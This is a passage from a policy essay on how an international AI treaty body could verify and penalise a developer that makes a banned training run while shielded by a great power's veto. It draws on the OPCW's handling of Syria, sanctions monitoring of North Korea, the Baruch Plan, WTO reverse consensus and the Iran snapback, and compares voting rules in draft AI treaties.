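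The opponents also tried to block the team's funding. In October 2018, 27 of the 41 members of the OPCW's Executive Council voted for the budget that included this funding, one too few to pass it. The full membership approved the budget a month later by 99 to 27. A joint Russian and Chinese proposal to send the plans to a working group lost by 82 to 30. McLeish also describes how, in April 2018, Dutch intelligence officers caught Russian agents near the OPCW's headquarters preparing to hack its wireless network. An AI body that held evidence about D would have to expect similar hacking attempts.

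The team began work in June 2019. Syria refused to let it in, although both the treaty and a binding Security Council resolution required Syria to cooperate. The team could not compel anyone to give evidence, so it relied on evidence available outside Syria. In its first report (OPCW, 2020), the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017.

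For its fifth report, the OPCW (2026) examined a 2016 chlorine attack on Kafr Zeita. The investigators reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, had laboratories analyse samples, and simulated over 40,000 trajectories for the gas cylinder found there. They also tested the Syrian government's claim that such incidents were staged, for example by planting a cylinder from an earlier attack, but found no concrete information to support it. They concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped the cylinder.

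Nebenzia (2020), in *Lettre datée du 19 juin 2020, adressée au Secrétaire général*, set out Russia's case against the first report, arguing that an investigation without a site visit was essentially invalid, that many sources were anonymous or sympathetic to the Syrian opposition, and that the phrase "reasonable grounds" showed the team was unsure. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) reported that in 2021 Russia still said the investigators had exceeded their mandate and that the real aim was regime change.

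Nebenzia's complaint about site visits is weak, because Syria kept the team out. His objection about the samples is harder to dismiss. He pointed out that a Syrian rescue group had handed over metal fragments from one attack almost eleven months afterwards, so nobody neutral could vouch for where they had been in the meantime. The team replies that its conclusions rest on many kinds of evidence that agree with each other. That agreement reduces the doubt but can't remove it when investigators arrive late and work from abroad.

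After President Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW could partly check the work it had done from outside Syria. The new government gave its investigators access and documents, though they never reached Kafr Zeita and expected to find little there after so long. The Associated Press (2026) reported in May that OPCW inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. The OPCW had said for years that it could not confirm Syria's declaration was complete, but it had to enter the country to find the weapons. An attack leaves victims and debris that investigators can study from abroad, but a hidden stockpile may leave no such evidence, and an unreleased AI model is more like the stockpile in this respect.

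### North Korea: eleven states do it themselves

A UN panel of experts had monitored the sanctions on North Korea since 2009, and the Security Council had renewed its mandate unanimously for fourteen years. In March 2024, thirteen members voted to renew it, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*, the United States said Russia had obviously cast the veto because the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations. Russia replied that the panel relied on newspaper headlines and poor photographs and served Western interests. China objected to the sanctions themselves, which it said had increased tension and hurt ordinary people.

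In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other Western or allied governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). It has no UN mandate and no right to enter anywhere. But the sanctions it monitors still bind every UN member, so it only has to report who is breaking them. An AI body might not have that legal advantage.

MSMT's first report, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), shows how uneven such evidence can be. The evidence on missiles is good. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, examined wreckage in Ukraine and found Korean lettering and a stamp that probably gives the year of manufacture in North Korea's calendar. Russia and North Korea both admitted the troop deployment a month before the report came out. The evidence on ammunition is much weaker. One unnamed participating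 state said Russian ships had carried as many as 9 million rounds in 2024. The report also gives an estimate from public sources of 4.2 to 5.8 million, for a longer period but fewer types of ammunition. Outsiders cannot judge the higher figure because they cannot see what it is based on.

In September 2026 the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) published *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026). It had warned 35 governments beforehand and included their replies where these added new information. The accompanying *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team* estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans work abroad, nearly all in China and Russia. The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026) gives this estimate as "around 100,000" and reports North Korea's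 objection that no third party may investigate its relations with other countries.

The MSMT published its first report fourteen months after the veto, while the OPCW's team took about twenty-nine months. But the MSMT's member governments were all already on the same side of the dispute, which makes the MSMT easier to dismiss. New American, Australian and EU sanctions followed in the autumn of 2026, and a joint statement welcomed them, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). All three had sanctioned North Korea for years, so the new sanctions are weak evidence that the reports can persuade an undecided government.

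An AI body could avoid some of this trouble by having its members agree on a permanent investigation team before anyone is accused. Willing governments could then supply evidence, but the body's own staff would judge it.

### What outsiders can learn about a training run

No AI treaty yet limits training runs, so nobody has tried to prove a breach of such a treaty from abroad. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how states might check for breaches. Its draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations. It measures computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip.

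#### Buildings and electricity

Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 of these chips are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use, and that intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000. But they also calculate that 16 chips could reach the 10^24 limit in two years. At that rate, if the work divides perfectly, 10,000 chips would need about 28 hours, and 1,000 chips, which might well escape notice, would need about twelve days.

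A high limit is much easier to police from outside. If the limit that D broke had been 10^27 operations, a thousand times higher, even 100,000 chips would have needed about four months to reach it. Satellites would have had plenty of time to photograph the building and its power supply.

Photographs cannot show what the chips are computing, though. Suppose outside evidence suggests that D kept 100,000 chips busy for 150 days. If D used them all for training, the run came to about 1.3 × 10^27 operations and broke the limit. If 40% of the chips were answering customers' questions instead, the run came to about 0.8 × 10^27 and was legal. Detailed electricity records might help distinguish the two cases, but P's power companies hold them.

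#### Chip sales and shipping records

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and their suppliers are spread across several countries, so sales and shipping records can show roughly how many chips D could have bought, even if P says nothing. These records are weaker evidence of how many chips D used, because it may have rented more from a cloud company or resold some of its own. Scher and colleagues also propose that governments require owners to report their chips and use police to find hidden ones, but P would not do this. If P makes its own chips, the most useful records are in P as well.

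#### Tests of the finished model

If D sells access to the new model abroad, laboratories in the willing states can test it. A big jump in ability would be suspicious but would not prove a large training run because, as Scher and colleagues point out, better algorithms and data let developers get more ability from the same amount of computing.

Testers could do more if D published the model's weights, the numbers (or parameters) that make up a trained model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter in use for every token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with two trillion parameters in use would pass 10^27 operations after about 83 trillion tokens. Testers could count the parameters from the weights, but they would have to guess whether D used 60 trillion tokens or 100 trillion. If D keeps the model for its own use, outsiders cannot test it.

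#### Whistleblowers

An employee with the run's logs could answer both questions. Insiders and dissidents have often been better than inspectors at exposing arms control violations. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes how an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002 and how defectors revealed the Soviet Union's biological weapons.

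In Iran's case, inspectors then went in and confirmed the violation. Inspectors investigating D could not enter, so they would have to compare the logs with evidence visible from outside, such as the number of chips D bought and the months when the data centre was busy. *Article IX* of another draft AI treaty proposes interviews with researchers and auditors inside high-risk organisations, but this depends on governments' cooperation. Without P's cooperation, the body could still interview former employees who have moved abroad. It should follow the OPCW team's rule of not approaching people if contact might endanger them.

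#### Intelligence from other states

Intercepted messages or a source inside D could show that its managers knew they were breaking the limit, which photographs and shipping records cannot. But the governments best placed to spy on D are probably P's rivals, and they will rarely let anyone publish the material. The ammunition figures show how little weight a sceptical reader gives to a secret source. The body's own analysts should at least be able to examine the evidence in confidence. Even then, the body would be wise to use secret intelligence as a guide to where to look and base its published finding on evidence that others can check.

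### How much proof for which step

The OPCW's team uses the "reasonable grounds" standard, which requires enough reliable information, consistent with other information, for "an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe" that someone was involved. The International Criminal Court uses a similar test to issue arrest warrants but requires much stronger evidence to convict. Reasonable grounds seem sufficient for publicly naming D, but not for asking governments to shut it out of markets worth $16 billion a year.

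An AI body could ask for more proof as its measures become more costly:

| Step against D | Standard of proof | What might meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and request an inspection | A credible indication | Satellite images of a data centre large enough for a banned run |
| Publish a finding | Reasonable grounds | Two independent kinds of evidence that agree, after D has had a chance to reply |
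| Suspend rights or services | More likely than not | Estimates that mostly fall above the limit, with allowance for chips serving customers |
| Recommend closing markets | Clear and convincing | Logs or similar direct evidence that match what outsiders can see |

The body should define these terms before it has a case. Otherwise D's defenders will present the name of the standard as an admission of doubt, as Nebenzia did. The investigators should also state in each finding which innocent explanations they tested, since D will suggest some.

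But a high standard of proof rewards D for hiding evidence. The International Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships. It held that Albania's control of the area did not oblige Albania to prove its innocence, but did allow Britain to rely more freely on indirect evidence. The same approach would work for D. If D says that 40% of its chips were serving customers but refuses to show records that would prove it, the body can give the claim little weight. The body should still require positive evidence of a large run, because D may have other reasons for refusing.

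### Whether refusing an inspection is itself a breach

There is some precedent for treating a refusal to cooperate as a breach in its own right. The OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), which suspended Syria's vote, criticises Syria's refusal to admit the investigation team in a separate paragraph from the attacks. But to regain its vote, Syria only had to declare its weapons and facilities and settle the open questions about its earlier declaration. It did not have to admit the team.

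The United States went further in January 2023, when it declared Russia in violation of New START, a treaty limiting both countries' nuclear weapons. Wasil and colleagues explain that the charge was about refused inspections and missed meetings, so the United States did not have to show that Russia had too many warheads. Both sides said they would keep to the limits. However, the United States was judging a case in which it was a party. For AI, the draft by Scher and colleagues would let the inspecting body deny permission for a training run if it could not see enough of the data.

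D may have an honest reason to turn inspectors away, such as fear that an inspector from a rival country will steal its methods. Similar worries about commercial secrets led the United States to reject a proposed method for checking compliance with the ban on biological weapons, according to Wasil and colleagues. D should therefore be able to object to particular inspectors and suggest another way to provide the same information. Scher and colleagues, for example, would let inspectors review data on site but not take storage devices away. If D still refuses after the body has considered its objections and set a deadline, the refusal should count as a breach.

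The penalty for refusing inspection also has to be high enough. If refusing cost D $1 billion and a proven violation cost it $16 billion, D would turn the inspectors away every time. The penalty for refusal should therefore rise each month towards the penalty for breaking the limit. This is hard on an innocent company with valuable secrets, so the body must offer an inspection that such a company could reasonably accept.

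All of this assumes that P joined the agreement or that D signed a contract with the body. Otherwise the refusal breaks no rule, and the body could say only that it could not verify the run. The willing states could still make an inspection a condition of sale, and a refusal would then lose D those sales without anyone having to prove how large its run was.

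## Voting rules that one power cannot block

Even if investigators prove that D turned the inspectors away, governments still have to vote on whether to penalise it, and P will block the penalty if a single objection is enough to do so.

Most international organisations do not give every member a veto. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review by a research group, cites a study of 266 organisations. About 45% decided by majority, 35% by unanimity and 20% by weighted votes, which give some members more say than others. According to the review, states readily join bodies that require unanimity, but those bodies struggle to act. Majority rule makes decisions easy but deters powerful states from joining. Security organisations tend to require unanimity, so majority rule may be hard to get in a body that could penalise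 a great power's AI company.

### One vote under seven rules

Suppose the AI body has a council of fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. The council votes on a penalty for D. Eleven members vote in favour, P and another permanent member vote against, and two abstain.

| Rule | What a penalty needs | Result for D |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | No member against | Fails |
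| Majority with vetoes, as in the Security Council | Nine votes, and no permanent member against | Fails |
| Simple majority | More votes for than against | Passes, 11 to 2 |
| Two-thirds of those voting | Nine of the thirteen votes cast | Passes |
| Reverse consensus | At least one member that refuses to reject it | Passes |
| Snapback | An earlier penalty, and no new vote to keep it suspended | The old penalty returns, but a first penalty is impossible |
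| Two-tier decision | Great-power consent for a binding order, two-thirds for a suspension or recommendation | No binding order, but the weaker measures pass |

Snapback works only if the council has already penalised D and then suspended the penalty, perhaps because D promised to let the inspectors in. When D breaks its promise, the council votes on whether to keep the penalty suspended, rather than on whether to reimpose it. The eleven vote no, so P has nothing to veto and the penalty returns.

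A two-thirds rule is much harder for P to block if abstentions don't count. Four votes in favour are then enough to beat two against, so P would have to persuade eight of the eleven supporters to abstain. If the rule is two-thirds of all fifteen members, the penalty needs ten votes, and P has to win over only two supporters. A small country that depends on P will find it much easier to abstain than to vote against a penalty it privately supports. When the OPCW's members suspended Syria's vote in 2021, so many states abstained that the motion would have failed if abstentions had counted. Counting only votes cast therefore suits an AI body better, but the treaty should also set a minimum, say eight votes in favour, so that four states can't penalise D while most others abstain.

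Majorities have outvoted permanent members of the Security Council. In June 2025 the 35-member board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its safeguards duties by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. However, the agency cannot impose sanctions, as Wasil and colleagues explain. The General Assembly cannot impose them either. The United States and Russia opposed two resolutions on military AI there, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Neither country could veto them, but such resolutions are not binding.

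Another approach is to give larger states more votes. *Harnessing AI*, a plan for an assembly to draft an AI treaty, would weight votes mainly by population and GDP. If the two counted equally, the United States would have about 15% of the votes and China about 17%. Neither could block a two-thirds decision alone, and together they would fall just short of the third needed to block one. A higher threshold would restore the veto. At the International Monetary Fund, changes to the rules need 85% of the votes, and Forethought notes that the United States is the only member with enough votes to block them alone. Weighting votes by AI computing power would probably also restore the veto.

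P could block reform of the Security Council itself, because all five permanent members must ratify any change to the Charter. The reform Wang wants in *Preparing the UN Security Council for Today’s Challenges* would not help here even if it were ratified. It would stop any single state from blocking an emerging consensus indefinitely, but P has a second permanent member on its side.

### The Baruch Plan

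In June 1946, less than a year after the UN Charter took effect, the United States made the first attempt to remove the veto for one dangerous technology. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. He told the commission that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

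*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how Baruch took over a detailed plan by State Department advisers and made it harsher. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, possibly by atomic attack. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered within days with a plan to ban atomic weapons and require the existing ones, all American, to be destroyed within three months. Each country would have punished violations under its own law, and the veto would have stayed.

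In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan and none against. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto, since nobody could control atomic energy worldwide without Soviet cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union both continued their bomb programmes during the talks, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

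Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed even without the attack on the veto. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By the middle of 1946 the American government had given up hope of international control, and both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda. The order of the steps was also unfair to the Soviet Union, which would have had to reveal its resources first, while the United States kept its bombs until later and could pull out halfway with little to lose. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The online essay *you need to know about the baruch plan* points out that the plan would also have denied the Soviet Union the chance to build its own bomb.

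The voting rule Baruch fought for may also have had little value. If a great power had broken the agreement, the only real sanction would have been the threat of war, and no voting rule makes it safe to attack a great power. The voting rule matters more in D's case because the penalty is lost business. Willing states can impose that penalty without fighting anyone, and a lawful decision helps them justify it.

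One failure in 1946 is weak evidence about whether great powers would ever give up a veto over AI penalties, but it does suggest that they will judge any such proposal by all its terms. If the country with the most advanced AI asked its rivals both to give up their veto and to open their data centres first, they would have good reason to suspect a trap.

The plan still has admirers. Rufo Guerreschi, who runs a campaign called the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, cites the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio's description of it as "an important avenue to explore".

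### Reverse consensus at the World Trade Organization

Trade negotiators had more success because they let every state keep its vote but changed what happened when states disagreed. Until 1995, under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a panel's ruling took effect only if all members accepted it, including the one that had lost. The European Community used this rule to block two rulings against its restrictions on banana imports, in 1993 and 1994.

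The WTO reversed the rule, so a ruling now stands unless every member, including the winner, votes to reject it. The winner has no reason to do so, and in three decades the members have never rejected a ruling this way. The same rule, called reverse consensus, applies when a state asks for a panel and when the winner asks for permission to retaliate. In 1997 the Europeans lost another case about bananas and could not block the result. Two years later the WTO allowed the United States to retaliate against $191 million a year of European exports.

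But WTO members kept the ordinary rule for choosing judges, which lets any state block an appointment. The WTO's appeals court is supposed to have seven judges, and three hear each case. The United States began blocking appointments in 2016, complaining that the judges exceeded their powers, missed deadlines and kept working on cases after their terms ended. By 11 December 2019 only one judge was left, too few to hear a case, and that judge's term ended in November 2020.

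A state that loses a World Trade Organization dispute can now appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. Since a ruling cannot take effect until the appeal is over, appealing blocks it indefinitely. In effect, every member again has the veto that negotiators removed in 1995. The EU, China and others have agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators instead, but this agreement does not bind states outside it.

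A great power could avoid the blame for vetoing a penalty against a developer by leaving the investigating panel without members or money instead. The United States disabled the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body by blocking appointments, and opponents of the chemical weapons investigation tried to block the OPCW's budget in 2018. An AI treaty should therefore let a majority fill posts and pass budgets. Judges could also stay in office until the council has chosen their successors.

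Reverse consensus also gives a lot of power to whoever brings the case. In the vote on D, the penalty would stand even if fourteen members opposed it and only one, perhaps P's main rival, was in favour. The WTO can accept this because independent judges have already examined the complaint. An AI body should use reverse consensus only after an independent panel has found a breach, and probably only for penalties the treaty fixed in advance.

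### Snapback and the sanctions on Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme, and the Security Council arranged to lift its sanctions. The Western governments worried that Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions. Resolution 2231 therefore let any state in the deal notify the Council that Iran was seriously breaking it. The Council then had thirty days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, the old sanctions returned.

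Britain, France and Germany sent this notice on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their right to send it was due to expire. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won four votes, with nine against and two abstentions. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions' return by six months failed by the same vote. The sanctions came back on 28 September, and neither Russia nor China could veto their return.

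Russia and China refused to recognise the result, arguing that the three European governments' notice was void because they had broken the deal themselves and skipped its dispute procedure. In October, Russia and China joined Iran in declaring that Resolution 2231 had expired. The EU put its own sanctions back within days, but no one could make Russia or China do the same. They can also obstruct the Council's monitoring of the sanctions, since its sanctions committees work by consensus.

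The United States had met a similar refusal in 2020, when it tried to trigger snapback two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the fifteen Council members disputed its right to do so, and the sanctions did not return. Even an automatic rule needs enough governments to agree that it was triggered properly. For an AI treaty, the safest trigger would be a written finding by an independent panel, since D's defenders could not dismiss that as a hostile government's accusation.

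Snapback still helped the Europeans, who can now say that they are carrying out a binding UN decision. A veto would have left them with no UN sanctions to apply. If an AI body restored an old penalty on D in the same way, P would ignore it, but other governments would have a legal reason to apply it.

The difficulty is getting the protecting power to agree to the first penalty. It would be more likely to agree before anyone had accused the developer. The treaty's drafters could therefore include a fixed set of trade restrictions that stay suspended for every developer that accepts inspections.

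*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) applies a similar idea to hardware. It proposes fitting AI chips with a security processor that lets them run only under agreed rules. Each set of rules would expire after, say, three months, and a chip without a valid set would lock itself. New rules would need the digital signatures of all the major states in charge, but a majority could extend the existing ones. A single state could therefore block stricter rules, but its veto would not shut down everyone's chips.

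Choosing how many states must sign an extension is hard. If one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If a majority were needed and only three states held the keys, two could threaten to let the third's chips lock. The system would also need chips and inspections that do not exist yet. But it would remove much of the usual advantage of blocking a decision, because D would need new permission every few months to keep its chips running.

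### Two draft treaties, two councils

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the race to build superhuman AI, has produced two draft treaties that handle the veto very differently. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The second is the agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025.

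#### The book's treaty

The book's treaty has a council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the Security Council have a seat each, and all the states in the treaty elect the other ten for two-year terms. Each seat has one vote. The council first tries to reach consensus. If it hasn't done so after 24 hours, it decides by a majority of those present and voting. Choosing or dismissing the head of the technical staff requires a two-thirds majority.

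If the council decides that a state has violated the treaty, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. The vote on D would pass by 11 to 2, and P could not block it in the council.

P would still have other ways to obstruct a vote. At least two-thirds of the council's fifteen members must take part for a vote to count, so six absences are enough to prevent one. If P, its ally and the two abstainers stayed away, P would need only two more members to do the same. The drafters could close this gap by counting every member that received proper notice as present.

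The inspection rules also contain something close to a veto. A majority of the council can order an inspection at short notice, and the state must then grant access within 24 hours. But both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors, so P could reject one after another. The draft requires the agency to keep lists of approved inspectors, but these would help only if P had to accept enough names in advance and could not remove them later.

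Amendments, including any change to the voting procedures, need the agreement of every member. This stops a majority from taking away P's seat, and it stops P from adding a veto once it starts losing votes. As a last resort P can leave, but it has to give twelve months' notice and remove or disable its large clusters of AI chips during that time. A state that leaves because it lost a vote might not comply with these conditions either.

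#### The November agreement

Scher and colleagues propose a council that starts with two members, the United States and China. Both must agree to any decision to do something new, and each can veto decisions by the technical body that runs the agreement from day to day. The council can admit more members, and it can invite other states to join its discussions as non-voting participants.

Their main reasons are that no agreement can work without the United States and China, which lead in AI, and that a small council can change the rules quickly when the technology changes. They also expect powerful states to join only if the terms suit their interests, and they leave negotiators to decide which other states get seats.

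If P is one of the two, D is safe from any penalty by the council. It is hard to see how the council could be a neutral arbitrator in disputes, as MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement suggests, when one of its two members is defending its own company. The draft also takes the veto away from the other three permanent members while making it almost absolute for these two. If D were French, for example, France would have no veto, and Washington and Beijing could decide the case between them.

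A veto can also stop a developer, if it applies to permission to train rather than to punishment. Under the November agreement, medium-sized training runs, which fall between the monitoring threshold and the ban, need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. An American company would therefore need China's consent before it could start one. If D ignored a refusal and trained anyway, its breach would be obvious, but the council still could not penalise it without P's consent.

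Both drafts let the head of the technical staff tighten the limits at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. A majority can keep the change under the book's treaty, while under the November agreement either power can let it lapse by doing nothing. The November agreement also requires the two powers to agree on who holds the post, so they could leave it empty, much as the United States did with the WTO's appeal judges.

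The great power protecting the developer might join the November agreement, but that agreement could not penalise the developer against the power's wishes. The book's treaty could, but the power would be harder to persuade to join it.

### A two-tier decision

A body could combine parts of both drafts by holding two votes. In the first, the great powers keep their veto over a binding order. If one of them uses it, the council holds a second vote, in which a large majority can take weaker measures. The following example continues the hypothetical timetable in which D refuses the inspectors on 1 March 2027 and an independent panel publishes its finding on 5 April.

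1. The finding goes straight onto the council's agenda. Nobody votes on whether to discuss it, so P cannot keep it off.
2. The members have until 12 April to agree on a binding order, for example that all of them must stop buying from D until it admits the inspectors. This needs ten of the fifteen votes and no permanent member against.
3. If a permanent member votes against the order, it has to give written reasons within 24 hours. The second vote takes place on 14 April without anyone having to request it.
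4. In the second vote, two-thirds of those voting can suspend the rights and services that the body gives D, and can recommend that governments close their markets to it. At least eight members must vote in favour.
5. The measures begin the next day and last until inspectors confirm that D has let them in. D can appeal in the meantime, and eight members can vote to lift the measures early.
6. If the council lifts the measures because D has promised to cooperate, and the panel finds that D has broken the promise, they return after thirty days unless two-thirds vote to keep them lifted.

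In the 12 April vote on D, P's objection defeats the binding order. Two days later, the suspension and the recommendation pass by 11 votes to 2. That is 44 days after the refusal, and by then D has gained about $1.5 billion from its breach.

P votes both times, like every other state. Some organisations bar a state from voting on its own dispute, but here P's vote would not change the result, and excluding P would only give it grounds for complaint.

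No published AI proposal appears to contain this procedure in full. The book's treaty comes close. Its council seeks consensus first and can then call for sanctions by majority vote, but it has no separate binding order that a great power could veto. Aarne and Petrie combine unanimity for new rules with a majority to extend old ones, but for chips, not penalties. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) would have a council decide on enforcement and an agency recommend measures to member states. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) leaves the enforcement body to later negotiations.

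The two-tier decision combines powers that other organisations already have. The IAEA's members can suspend a state by a two-thirds vote, according to Forethought. Since 1950, the UN General Assembly has claimed the right to recommend action when a veto blocks the Security Council.

Intelsat, an organisation that ran communications satellites, offers a precedent for making a decision easier after a deadline. Under its initial rules, important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which meant winning over at least one European member. After 60 days, as Forethought explains, the extra share dropped to 8.5%, which the Americans could reach without the Europeans. Intelsat's rule favoured a great power, but the same mechanism would here help smaller states overcome a great power's opposition.

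The first vote would probably not succeed very often. A binding order would threaten all of D's revenue, while a recommendation would threaten only the part that comes from the willing states, so on money alone P would always choose the recommendation. The first vote is still worth holding because P has to object in public and explain why. P may also prefer a mild order that it has helped to write, such as an inspection by people it trusts, to a recommendation that it cannot control. Britain and France let a voluntary arms embargo on South Africa pass in 1963 for broadly similar reasons.

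P would also put pressure on the ten elected members before the second vote. If all fifteen members vote, six votes against would block the measures, so P and its ally would need four more. Getting them would be difficult but not impossible for a country that can offer loans, chips or military protection.

### The case for keeping the veto

Some people who want strong rules for AI would still keep the veto. Their most practical reason is that great powers might not join without it. Guerreschi argues that a perfect treaty signed by a hundred countries would not matter if the United States and China stayed out. Forethought tentatively links America's absence from the International Seabed Authority to developing countries' refusal to accept weighted voting. If P will join only with a veto, a majority rule may leave the body with no right to inspect D.

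Great powers do sometimes accept rules that can go against them. The United States helped to create reverse consensus at the WTO because it expected to win many cases. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states may also accept majority rule if they cannot tell who will end up in the minority. This is less likely for AI, since the United States and China both know that the leading developers are theirs. A power can also join a system willingly and disable it when it starts to lose, as later happened at the WTO. The two-tier decision requires a smaller concession from P, which keeps its veto over anything that would bind it. In return, P lets others adopt suspensions and recommendations, which they could largely do without P anyway.

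A second reason for the veto is that it stops the UN from ordering its members into a confrontation with a nuclear-armed state, which matters more than any single penalty. Baruch's talk of atomic punishment shows how badly a system without a veto could go wrong. This is a good argument for keeping the veto over force and binding orders, but a much weaker one for keeping it over a suspended licence or a recommendation to stop buying a company's products. A council that can never act may increase the danger, because governments that feel threatened will act alone. Both of MIRI's drafts already allow individual states to use sabotage or force as a last resort.

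The hardest objection to answer is that rivals could misuse a majority vote. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one state, and warn that other countries could together force a leading country to share its technology. D's competitors in the willing states would certainly welcome its exclusion. Requiring unanimity guards against this misuse, but it also lets the government most willing to take risks set the limit for everyone.

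The procedure above has other ways to limit the abuse. The council can act only after an independent panel has found a breach of a rule that existed beforehand, and D can challenge the decision before a judge. These safeguards would also protect a developer in India or South Korea, whereas the veto protects only companies that one of the five permanent members is willing to defend. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could write a ban on unfair rules precisely enough for a chip to apply it. Human judges can work with vaguer language, and trade judges have long had to decide whether a rule that looks neutral is aimed at one country.

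Aarne and Petrie also suggest a minimum set of permitted computing that no later rule could take away, like a bill of rights. States might accept being outvoted if they knew the most they could lose. They would still not accept being kept out of advanced AI research indefinitely, which is another reason to end the penalty on D as soon as D lets the inspectors in.

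## Suspending rights, licences and services

The council members who voted to penalise D can suspend its rights and services without going through the Security Council, because the body withdraws only what it grants. A trade ban needs the help of dozens of governments, but one employee of the body can end D's access to a shared database in a few minutes. P can vote against the suspension, but the suspension requires no action inside P that it could obstruct. International bodies can suspend permanent members of the Security Council too. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, suspended Russia in 2023.

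A suspension hurts a member only as much as the member valued what it lost, and most international bodies give their members rather little. The best record of this in practice comes from the OPCW, which suspended Syria in April 2021 and restored its rights in July 2026.

### The steps in the chemical weapons treaty

Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, sets out steps that begin with a request and end with a report to the United Nations. The Executive Council, which has 41 members, and the Conference, which includes every state in the treaty, share responsibility for these steps.

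| Step | What Article XII provides | When it happened to Syria |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Executive Council asks the state to put matters right | 9 July 2020 |
| Deadline | The Executive Council sets a time limit | 90 days, to 7 October 2020 |
| Restriction of rights | The Conference may restrict or suspend the state's rights until it complies | 21 April 2021 |
| Collective measures | The Conference may recommend measures to all members if the treaty's purpose is at risk of serious damage | 30 November 2023 |
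| Referral | The Conference must bring especially grave cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council | 30 November 2023 |

The Conference can take the last two steps without trying the others first. Only the referral is compulsory, and any Security Council action that follows it can be vetoed. Syria Direct judged in *Global chemical weapons watchdog strips Syria of its voting rights* (2021) that a referral was therefore unlikely to produce further sanctions.

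The procedure is also slow. The OPCW's investigators blamed Syria's air force on 8 April 2020, and the Conference suspended Syria 378 days later. About half of that time passed after October 2020, when the Director-General reported that Syria had missed the deadline. Over the same length of time, D would gain about $12.4 billion and could finish a long training run with months left.

### How the abstentions decided the vote

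The Conference suspended Syria by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, the first time the OPCW had suspended a member. Russia, China and Iran voted against. France led the group of 46 states behind the proposal. Quinn and Masterson report that talks on a text acceptable to everyone had failed.

The motion to strip Syria of its voting rights needed two-thirds of the votes, and it passed because the OPCW doesn't count abstentions. According to DW's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog* (2021), 136 states took part, of which 34 abstained. The 87 supporters were 85% of the 102 states that voted for or against, but only 64% of all 136. If abstentions had counted, the motion would have needed 91 votes and failed.

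Abstentions did not count, so it would have taken 44 votes against to defeat the 87 in favour. Russia and China would have needed 29 more governments to side openly with Syria, nine days after a second report had blamed its air force for a chlorine attack.

Leaving abstentions out of the count can hide a fall in support, as it did in November 2023, when the Conference voted on collective measures against Syria. KSAT's *Members of global chemical weapons watchdog vote to keep Syria from getting* (2023) gives the result as 69 to 10, with 45 abstentions. Support had fallen by 18 states since 2021, yet the share of votes in favour rose from 85% to 87%. Those 69 states were 36% of the OPCW's members. A shrinking group can keep tightening measures while most members abstain or don't vote. The minimum of eight votes in the AI council would prevent this.

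### What the suspension did to Syria

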